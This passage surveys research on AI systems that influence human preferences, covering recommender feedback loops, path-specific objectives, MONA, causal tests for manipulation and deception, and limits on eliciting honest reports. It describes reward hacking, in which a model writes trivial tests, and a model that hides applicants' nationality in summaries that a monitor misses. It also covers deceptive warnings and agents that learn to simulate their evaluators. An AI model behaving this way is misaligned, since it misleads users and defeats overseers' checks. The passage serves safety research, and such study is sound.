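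The incentive to influence a person can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Over 5 steps, influence earns 4 points in total and leaving them alone earns 5. Over 6 steps, influence is better, by 10 points to 6. It remains better up to 15 steps, where it leads by 19 to 15, but over 16 steps it earns 15 and leaving them alone earns 16. To pick a safe horizon, a designer would have to know these rewards in advance, and they differ for each kind of influence.

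A designer may also misjudge how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but its prediction includes what the viewer will do next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the designers keep retraining it on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. They add that real recommender systems are messier, and that nobody has yet studied how much this limits the systems' influence.

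### Sharing a function that someone has to choose

The feed that uses real-time reward shares Bob's utility function at every moment, in the sense that its reward for each step equals the step's value to him. From the second step on, it gives him what he asks for, but it has turned him into someone he didn't want to be.

Unlike in the file deletion game, more information would not help here. Carroll and colleagues assume that the feed already has both of Bob's reward functions and an exact model of how he moves between them, yet the two functions still conflict.

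Bob and the feed could share a single function if it took his cognitive state, including his current preferences, as an input. The function would still have to specify how much it's worth to show conspiracy theories to a Bob who has come to like them. Using his rating at the time gives the real-time objective again. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be rewritten as a single ordinary reward function if the state of the world includes a record of everything that has happened. An agent and its principal can therefore always share a function in the formal sense, but somebody has to choose the rule first, and Bob would choose a different one before his preferences changed than after.

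The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. With a weight of w on the original Bob and 1 − w on the conspiracy theorist, converting him is better when

$$-100w + 100(1-w) \;>\; 10w - 100(1-w)$$

which holds if w is below about 0.65. The average gives a definite answer for any weight, and equal weights would favour converting him. But Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights can be kept separate from the utilities. The original Bob's rating of −100 already includes how little he cares about pleasing the conspiracy theorist he might become.

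This ambiguity doesn't arise when all of a person's possible selves would choose the same policy, because an agent that follows it does what each of them would choose. The ambiguity can also be described too darkly. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's example with the same numbers as the story of a personal trainer whose nudges seem welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh changing selves.

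### Informed and higher-order preferences

Many philosophers would deny that Bob's two reward functions matter equally. They would count only what he would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly, or what he wants to want. An agent that shared this deeper function would have a fixed target and would treat the conspiracy theorist's ratings as mistaken about what is good for him.

This view works well for temptation. If Alice orders fast food but still wishes she didn't want it, the assistant can use that wish to decide which of her requests to follow. The economist David George argues that people's second-order preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) seldom change in step with their first-order ones, so they can often serve as a standard. They can't if the assistant has soothed away Alice's worries about her health, because she no longer has the wish. Bob's selves also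 disagree in their second-order preferences, since each wants the feed to treat him the way that self prefers, even after he has changed.

Appealing to what Bob would want if he were fully informed avoids this, provided that his informed preferences don't depend on which self acquires the information. But those preferences are hard to discover. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to try. The system could infer them from Bob's actual, biased choices, but this requires an accurate model of his biases, and earlier work shows that a system can't in general learn someone's biases and preferences together from behaviour alone. Alternatively, someone could put Bob in the position of an ideal observer, who judges without bias. In the philosopher Roderick Firth's version, this observer is omniscient, so no real person could take up that position.

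Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how people form preferences and conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the probabilities are the same. After making a choice, they often value the chosen option more, especially if their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks Taylor, who is undecided, whether to look up cooking schools may therefore create the preference it then reports.

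This objection is weaker against some informed preferences than others. An agent can know that Bob would rather not be deceived without carefully interviewing him, and one question probably has little effect on a firm conviction. The objection matters most for questions that people haven't yet settled for themselves, because that is where an agent has the most influence.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI systems affect the development of preferences over time, instead of looking for one set of preferences to satisfy. Changes in preferences should, among other things, be coherent, based on good evidence and endorsed by the person on reflection. Bob's conversion would presumably fail the evidence test, though he endorses it afterwards. This test depends on whether his new preferences rest on true beliefs, a standard from outside his utility function. The test is less useful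 for Derek, who could know every fact about a poet's life, want that life beforehand and still regret it later.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about people whose moral judgements shift over time. An AI system should probably follow a later answer that comes from thinking a case through, but it may be right to ignore other changes. An agent would therefore have to treat two people differently if their answers changed in the same way but for different reasons. One response is to train the agent so that it gains nothing by changing what people want.

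## A recommender trained with one causal path removed

Designers who can't decide which opinions Bob ought to have may still be able to arrange that his feed gains nothing by changing them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that picks a series of posts for a user and maximises clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable. In the diagram, the posts affect clicks in two ways:

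posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The lower path allows a control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the recommender has an incentive to show posts that provoke strong emotions.

Everitt and colleagues' redesign rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender's posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect its reward. It still looks for posts that the user would like, because they raise predicted clicks.

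A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of this redesign, shows what it achieves. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click a cat post 50% of the time and a first panda post 40% of the time. Clicking a panda post makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one. The average number of clicks is:

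| Posts | Real clicks | Clicks predicted for the original user |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that earns real clicks shows pandas, and the redesigned one shows cats.

This works only if the prediction model doesn't absorb the effects of earlier posts. In records of ordinary sessions, everyone who reached a second panda post had already clicked the first, so a model trained on those records would predict a click every time, and the recommender would again earn 2.00 for pandas. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict whether a user would click each post if they saw it alone. Carey and colleagues earlier proposed showing only one post to each user, or assuming that posts don't affect each other. The commenter objects that this assumption is false in practice and that one post per user leaves little data.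 Real recommenders also pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate anyone's original opinions from their later ones.

### Delicate states

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the redesign into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). A person's political beliefs are an example.

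A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no accepted ranking of its values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. Designers may also be unable to enforce a reward. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent can rewrite it to remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit by moving a market price. Finally, designers may want a division of labour, like that of judges who apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

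Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

### The path-specific objective

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. To train an agent this way, designers take four steps:

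1. They choose a default action, ā, such as showing posts at random.
2. They work out how the delicate variables, Z, would develop if the agent took the default action.
3. For each action a that the agent could take, they calculate the utility if Z developed as in step 2 and everything else responded to a.
4. They train the agent to choose the action for which this utility is highest on average.

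The agent therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent will act again, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later actions.

The formula uses the same nested counterfactual as the definition of a control incentive. In the locked-room example, suppose access to the room is the delicate variable and staying put is the default. Fetching the key then scores −1 and staying scores 0, so the agent stays.

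Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no control incentive on the delicate variables, Z. Holding Z at its default values amounts to deleting the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. No directed path then leads from the decision to Z, so the graphical theorem rules out a control incentive. The proof applies to the edited diagram, because an agent trained on this objective acts as if that diagram were accurate. The causal effects represented by the deleted arrows still exist in the real world, so the agent may affect Z.

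The paper's first test is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1. The short route is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its current value. They then evaluate the agents with a corrected reward, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 for pushing the person.

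| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short way because the person no longer blocks it. The method therefore lets an agent respond to changes in the delicate state without giving it a reason to cause them. The designers could have penalised barging here, but for a subtle state they wouldn't know what to penalise.

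Several earlier proposals are versions of this method. Everitt and colleagues' redesign, for example, holds the user's preferences at their starting values. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) had already formalised the idea for an AI that maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect of its actions on the program that computes the reward. Taylor credits the idea to Chris Olah.

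### Choosing the default

The guarantee holds for any default action, but a bad default can produce the behaviour the method was meant to prevent. Suppose the site's default is to show five panda posts. The designers then score posts using the opinions the user would have after seeing those five, so pandas score 2.00 and cats 0.97. The recommender shows pandas and makes the user fond of them, although it has no control incentive on the user's opinions.

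Farquhar and colleagues prefer to set the default by simulating how the delicate state would develop under a policy the designers trust. If designers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume it keeps its current value if they expect little change. These estimates must not depend on what the agent does, since that would restore the removed causal path.

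The choice of default also partly determines which of the user's preferences count. Keeping the current value favours the preferences the user has now, while simulating a trusted policy favours those the user would have developed under that policy.

### The recommender experiment

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used for their main test. In it, a recommender predicts which type of article each user will click. Users become more interested in whatever type it shows them, and good recommendations bring them back more often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing what its users like and which users it has.

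Each recommender learns from individual clicks and ignores its effect on later ones. But a second process, called population-based training, runs 20 recommenders side by side and periodically replaces the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. A recommender that has made its users predictable does well in this comparison, so the process copies it. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training raised accuracy but also made users' interests change faster and further. It increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

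A simpler test used agents trained to maximise only their current reward in a game where each plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one, so these agents should always defect. They nearly always did without population-based training, but they often cooperated when it was used with many agents in the population. The procedure that selects among agents can therefore restore an incentive that the designer removed from an agent's own objective.

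Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each learner eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping only weakens the incentive. The copies also become less alike over time.

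In their experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty, reasoning that building loyalty through good service is acceptable. They cut the causal path through preferences in the selection step, comparing recommenders as if users' preferences had developed by default. The experiment had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and each of the 100 runs lasted 2,000 steps. The researchers measured how far preferences and loyalties moved from their starting points and how accurate the recommendations were.

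| Method | Change in users' preferences |
|---|---|
| Population-based training with no remedy | Largest among the methods without swapping |
| Path-specific, preferences held at the start | Smaller |
| Path-specific, preferences follow a simple rule | Smaller |
| Path-specific, preferences simulated under random recommendations | Smaller, by a slightly wider margin |
| Context swapping | Small at first, but larger in the end |
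| Random recommendations | Some change even without any learning |

The path-specific recommenders were about as accurate as the ordinary one, had the same effect on loyalty, and took less than 15% longer to train. Context swapping slowed learning at first but later improved accuracy. The more accurate recommendations changed preferences more.

None of the methods stopped users' preferences from changing, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. Even an accurate recommender strengthens their existing tastes by showing them the same topics repeatedly. Krueger and colleagues built this effect into the simulation, so the experiment can't show how large it is among real users.

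### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive helps even less if the posts that best suit someone's current opinions also make those opinions worse. Suppose a reader's current opinions lead him to click an alarming post 60% of the time and an ordinary one 50% of the time, and each alarming post makes his views more extreme. A recommender rewarded for the clicks predicted from his original opinions will always show him the alarming post, so it radicalises him even though doing so adds nothing to its score.

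Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a program that chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game. A longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally good, but if the player loses to someone with the flashy sword, she overrates it and buys it. If the designers reward the program for the purchases she would make with her original ranking of the swords, the program gains nothing by misleading her, because with that ranking she would buy the longsword after either match.

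But the match also teaches the player about the game, which affects what she buys too. If what she learns is correlated with how she ranks the swords, the program can change her ranking by choosing opponents for what they teach her. Armstrong and Gorman warn that it may then behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. One of the researchers behind the redesign agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from influence, and said the team had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer.

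The designers could also cut the path through the player's knowledge. The commenter with the panda example points out that each further cut makes the program worse at raising purchases, and that designers who intend to cut every path might as well pick opponents at random.

The method also doesn't make the agent protect people's existing preferences. To keep a player's preferences from changing, Carroll and colleagues' kitchen robot blocked her from picking up an onion. With a path-specific objective, the robot's score would depend on what she would do with her default preferences, so it would gain nothing by keeping her from developing new ones. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people also change their preferences in response to good arguments and evidence.

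### What designers have to know

To score panda posts, the designers need to know what a user would click if they saw panda posts but their opinions developed as if they had seen cat posts. Farquhar and colleagues show that no experiment can measure this beyond the first step. For example, whether a user stays on the site affects both their later clicks, which count toward the score, and their later opinions, which the designers hold at the default. If the user would stay for pandas and leave for cats, the designers must treat them as having stayed when calculating clicks and as having left when calculating opinions.

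A simulator can run both versions with the same random events and combine them. Outside a simulator, designers need further assumptions they can't fully test. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive if the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action, but the agent then plans for a user who differs from the real one.

The designers also need the right causal graph, which the mobile game shows is easy to get wrong, and a way to observe the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs. They have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, an ethical choice that the mathematics doesn't settle, and judge whether those parts are stable. One bad side effect can prove that a state is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove stability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, though this is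 weaker evidence that they would stay stable under a feed that pushes the same person in one direction every day.

### The tutor

An agent can often help someone most by changing what they believe. Suppose a tutoring program can either explain a method to a student or give her the answer. The explanation is worth 2 directly, because it helps her finish the exercise, and 8 through its effect on her beliefs about the subject. The answer is worth 3 directly and teaches her nothing.

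| Tutor's action | Direct value | Value through beliefs | Total | Score with the belief path cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the method | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Gives the answer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A tutor that shares the student's utility function explains the method. With the belief path cut, the tutor gives her the answer instead, and she loses 7 units of utility. Making the explanation the default doesn't help, because the designers would then assume that she learns the method whatever the tutor does. That adds 8 to both scores, so giving the answer would still score higher, 11 to 10.

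Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) observe in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that an agent trained this way will not deceive a person, but will also not "persuade, teach, or coordinate" with them. They tested the method in two small games. In the first, a weak army gains 2 if it avoids an attack and 1 if it retreats, which it would otherwise prefer to do. If it defends, the enemy takes it for a strong army and doesn't attack, so it gets 2. If it can't influence the enemy's decision during training, it learns to retreat, which honestly reveals that it is weak.

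In the second game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to another player, who bets on the number. The informed player usually gains when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The informed player can affect its own utility only through the other player's decision. Removing that path in training gave every report the same score, so the informed player learned nothing and the other player had to guess, with a one in three chance of being right.

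Their alternative, shielding, accepts each new policy only if it passes a check for deception. With shielding, the informed player learned to report honestly, and the bets were always right. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from and a definition of deception that a program can apply. The researchers' program checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

The tutor's designers could instead treat only the student's trust in the tutor as delicate. Suppose 7 of the 8 units come from what she learns about the subject and 1 from her growing trust. Explaining then scores 9, and the tutor teaches. But the designers would have to measure her learning and her trust separately, and a good explanation probably increases both.

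### Approval in place of later results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer another way to restore the reason to teach. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens afterwards. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. They prove that the agent has control incentives on the current state and its current rewards, but none on later states or rewards. They describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case with no reward from the environment.

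In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made its code look better than it was. When trained with MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor missed the signal. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. But the hidden signal returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with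 the actual result of a fixed model's decision. The forecast therefore has to depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

If the tutor's overseer expects the explanation to be worth 8 later, explaining scores 10 and the tutor teaches. Any forecast above 1 would be enough. But suppose a new teaching method is worth 2 now and 13 later, and the overseer expects only 5 later. The new method scores 7, so the tutor keeps to the familiar explanation and the student loses 5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept this kind of loss. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players during the game and later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn to make such a move. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered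 limited, and recommended developing it for more capable ones.

The tutor still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast, for example by making a lesson look more useful than it is. MONA prevents only strategies that need more than one step, so it doesn't stop a tutor from winning approval by flattering the student in a single reply.

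## Whether causal structure can separate persuasion from manipulation

Cutting the path through the student's beliefs removed any reason the tutor had to mislead her, but also its reason to teach her. Designers would like a finer criterion that lets an agent inform and persuade people but not manipulate them. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, though philosophers disagree about the definition. If the arrows in a diagram could distinguish manipulation from persuasion, designers could check for it without judging each message.

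### Asking what someone wants and changing it

Suppose an assistant books a holiday for its principal, who is equally likely to prefer the sea or the mountains. The kind of trip she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other kind is worth 0, but a mountain trip costs her 3 more. If the assistant books the sea without asking, the trip is worth 5 to her on average. If it asks first, the average is (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5. It could also show her pictures of beaches until she prefers the sea, which would annoy her enough to reduce the trip's value from 10 to 9.5. An assistant that scores the trip by what she wants on the day she travels will show her the pictures, because 9.5 is more than 8.5.

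The two plans follow different paths:

question → her answer → booking → utility

pictures → her preference → utility

Learning her preference requires information about it and some influence over whether she answers, while shaping it requires influence over the preference itself. A diagram with separate nodes for her preference and her answer therefore distinguishes the two plans. The assistant that asks has an instrumental control incentive on her answer but none on her preference. It has no reason to dictate that answer, because if she said "sea" regardless of what she wanted, the average would fall back to 5.

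Protecting the preference node doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama and can't change that preference. The user watches anything that matches the preference and anything addictive. The recommender earns 1 whenever the user watches, so either kind of content earns it the same reward. The paper calls the policy of showing addictive content manipulative, even though no path runs from the recommender's decision through the preference.

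The test also fails when a question changes the preference it asks about, as Kanwal and Tran's evidence suggests some questions do. Suppose that 20% of the people who would have preferred the other option switch to whichever one the assistant names first. Naming the sea first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, and naming the mountains first is worth 8.2. The question now has a path through her preference to utility, just as the pictures do. The effect is much smaller than the 3.5 that the assistant gains by learning her answer, but the arrows don't show the size of an effect.

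A path-specific objective would help here. If the designers score the trip by what she would have wanted had she not been asked, both wordings are worth 8.5, and asking is still worth more than not asking. But someone who has never thought about the choice may have had no preference before the question, in which case the designers have no preference to hold fixed.

### A true warning and a false one

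Now suppose an AI guide advises a walker who is about to set out along a ridge. The valley route is worth 5 to her, and the ridge is worth −20 on average because it is dangerous that day. In one case, rocks have fallen on the ridge and the guide tells her so. In the other, the ridge is clear of rocks but lightning is likely. She never takes storm forecasts seriously, so the guide tells her that rocks have fallen. She believes the guide and takes the valley route in both cases. Both messages gain her 25, and both follow the same path:

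message → her belief → her choice → utility

A criterion that forbids incentives on her beliefs flags both warnings. Comparing the strength of the incentives doesn't help, since they are equal.

The guide could also keep her off the ridge in the storm without telling her anything false. It could list the ridge's real drawbacks and leave out the valley's, or tell her that her children would never forgive her if she fell. Each test in the table looks for something more specific than a path:

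| Test | True warning | False warning | One-sided truths | Appeal to guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the guide have sent it even if the facts it reports were different? | No | Yes | No | It reports no facts |
| Does the guide intend to change her state of mind? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it get round her reasoning? | No | Only if false premises count | Arguably | Yes |
| Would it fail if she knew what the guide was doing? | No | Yes | Probably | Not necessarily |
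| Does it leave her worse off? | No | No | No | No |

### Whether the message follows the truth

To apply the first test, designers can add a node for the state of the ridge, with an arrow into the guide's message. They then check whether the guide's policy uses that information. A guide that reports fallen rocks every day fails the test, even on days when the report is true. This seems right, because the walker learns nothing from its reports.

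A message can vary with the facts without being true. A guide that always reports the opposite of what it observes passes a test that checks only for this variation, since its reports change whenever the facts do. Designers therefore also have to require that the report is true at face value.

One-sided truths meet both requirements. Every drawback the guide lists is real, and the guide would have left out any that weren't. But the walker may conclude that the valley route has no drawbacks, and she would have concluded this whatever condition it was in. A stricter test would require her beliefs about everything relevant to depend on the facts. No message covers everything, however, so somebody has to decide what is relevant to her choice.

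### Whether the agent intends the change

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He intends the payment, because he would not have started the fire if the insurer had been certain to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

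In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent has a reason to choose π for its effect on Y if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,U_{Y_\pi}\,]$$

The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. To exclude side effects, the definition requires that no smaller set satisfy the inequality. The full definition also fixes each variable only in the circumstances where the agent's effect on it matters.

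This test separates two assistants that ask the same question about the holiday. If the assistant scores the trip by what the principal wants on the day, it names the sea first. If she were certain to end up with the same preference either way, naming the mountains first would be just as good, so the assistant intends its effect on what she wants. If it scores the trip by what she would have wanted unasked, both wordings are equally good, and any change in her preference is a side effect. But the side effect may be as large as the intended one, and a rule against intended changes doesn't protect her from it.

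Intention doesn't separate the two warnings, because the guide intends the walker to believe that rocks have fallen whether or not they have. This counts as intention because the guide would do as well by staying silent if she were certain to believe it anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical condition for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, as it is for Carey's notion of intent.

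Combining intention with truth gives the definition of deception that applied to the doctor, which does separate them. It also covers the one-sided list if the guide intends the walker to believe, falsely, that the valley route has no drawbacks. It does not cover the appeal to guilt, which need not give her any false belief.

Ward and colleagues offer their definition as a precise alternative to saying that a system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", a phrase they quote from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues. They also suggest testing for intention, without knowing an agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a possible heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was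 on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They caution that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model of the world as the definition assumes.

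### Whether the influence passes through reasoning

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation by its process. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they withstand the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

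Ward and colleagues' recommender example might help state part of the distinction between persuasion and manipulation causally. They describe a hypothetical user who isn't tempted by addictive content and watches only what matches their preference. With this user, the recommender still earns 1 for showing preferred content but earns 0 for showing addictive content. One could therefore count influence as manipulative if it wouldn't work on a person without the weakness it exploits.

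The appeal to guilt probably fails this test. The false warning passes, because a walker who reasons perfectly from a false premise still takes the valley route, so the definition has to mention misrepresentation separately. Making the hypothetical walker fully informed helps only if the test is applied to her beliefs. She would know that no rocks had fallen but would still take the valley route because of the lightning, so a test of her choice alone would pass the false warning.

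Designers also can't simply forbid influence that passes through emotion. The true warning may frighten the walker, but fear of falling rocks is reasonable, and so is considering how her children would feel. Someone has to decide which responses count as good reasoning before a causal diagram can show which messages bypass it.

### Covertness, harm and consent

The paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues also considers covertness and harm. One test for covertness is whether the influence would still work if disclosed. The guide can say "rocks have fallen, and I'm telling you this so that you'll take the valley route" without weakening a true warning. The false warning would fail if the guide explained what it was doing. But the appeal to guilt may work even on someone who sees how it works, and the beach pictures may work even if the assistant labels them as advertising. Some covert influence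 is also harmless, such as when friends hide their plans for a surprise party.

Harm is a poor test of manipulation by an agent that shares its principal's utility function. Such an agent influences her only when it expects her to benefit by that function, so a test based on the same function and beliefs would permit every method the agent chose. The false warning passes this test because it gains her 25. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome, and count manipulation as harmful in itself even if it changes nothing. They note that the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting manipulative techniques only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

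One could instead ask whether the principal endorses the influence. Causal structure helps here because a message can't affect an opinion she held earlier, and so can't have produced consent she had already given. The message can affect her approval afterwards, so an agent that needs this approval may be able to create it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice approved of her assistant's influence only afterwards.

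Prior consent also has weaknesses, because an earlier message may have influenced it and people can't always foresee what they will think of a change. Derek wanted to be a poet and then hated being one. Others would refuse an experience they would later be glad to have had. Consent can also permit what other tests forbid. If the walker tells the guide in spring that it may say anything that keeps her off a ridge in a storm, she has authorised the false warning. Requiring approval both before and after the change comes close to ParetoUD, which often permits only inaction.

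### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule can always identify the right behaviour from the formal model alone, even if a right answer exists. They compare Bob, whose feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone.

| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
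| What the agent can do | Show conspiracy theories | Nudge her to exercise |
| State of mind at the start | As he was | Tired |
| State of mind this produces | Conspiracy theorist | Energised |
| First self's rating of the action, and of inaction | −100, +10 | −100, +10 |
| Changed self's rating of the action, and of inaction | +100, −100 | +100, −100 |

The agent's options, their effects and all the ratings are the same in both cases. Suppose the feed should respect Bob's original preferences and the trainer should respect Diana's energised ones. A rule based only on the formal model gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong about one of them.

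The argument needs only one pair of stories with the same model and different right answers. The feed and the trainer may not be such a pair. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, because she may have good reasons to want to be left alone. If so, the feed and the trainer should both do nothing. But the two warnings are such a pair for anyone who thinks giving the false one is wrong, as long as the diagram leaves out whether rocks have fallen.

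Adding a node for the rocks separates the warnings, so perhaps the models of Bob and Diana also just leave out the facts that make us judge them differently. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description. One possible refinement they mention is to model beliefs separately and score each step as the person would rate it if their beliefs were correct.

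The refinement works for this pair if Bob's new enthusiasm rests entirely on false beliefs. With correct beliefs, he would rate everything as he did originally, so the feed leaves him alone. If Diana has no false beliefs in either mood, correcting beliefs doesn't change her ratings, and the trainer still does better over ten steps by nudging her.

Modelling beliefs separately doesn't work for every case. The app that put its user in a generous mood gave her no false beliefs, so it would still send her the unwanted messages. Carroll and colleagues expect that including everything relevant will be very hard, and point out that this approach still requires value judgements.

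A finer model also depends on labels that its structure doesn't determine. For example, a diagram might have one path from a message to a choice through "weighing the evidence" and another through "panic". Swapping the two labels would leave the arrows and numbers unchanged but reverse which path counts as manipulation. A causal model can show which path a message takes once people have agreed what the nodes represent and which ones an agent may use.

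### Rewarding honest reports

Several of these tests depend on what the agent believes. If designers could train the guide to report its beliefs honestly, they could ask it whether it thought rocks had fallen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honest reports.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A guide that reports a clear ridge because its sensor has failed is honest but not truthful. If an evaluator could always check the truth, an agent that wanted to be marked correct would do best to report its best guess. In practice, an evaluator can only reward answers that match its own best guess. An agent could therefore learn to give the answer the evaluator would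 believe, which they call simulating the evaluator.

Suppose rangers mark the guide's reports using a webcam, while the guide also has sensors in the ground. In 5% of the training cases, the webcam freezes before rocks fall, so the rangers think the ridge is clear. An honest guide is marked correct 95% of the time, but one that reports what it predicts the rangers will think is marked correct every time. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. It shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent, meaning one that adopts an optimal policy however the circumstances change, simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because the agent can't learn to exploit them.

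The impossibility theorem applies to an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. According to the theorem, if the training method does not favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable in the training circumstances, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than an honest agent. If the webcam never froze in training, both guides were always marked correct, so the designers can't tell from the marks which guide they have. The guides first differ when the webcam freezes after training.

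The theorem shows only that scoring an agent's behaviour can't rule out dishonesty, not that training will produce a dishonest agent. It doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on interpretability, which tries to read a system's beliefs from its internal workings. To simplify the problem, they assume that the questions are about the values of particular variables, that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. They also assume that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world, which they consider too optimistic.

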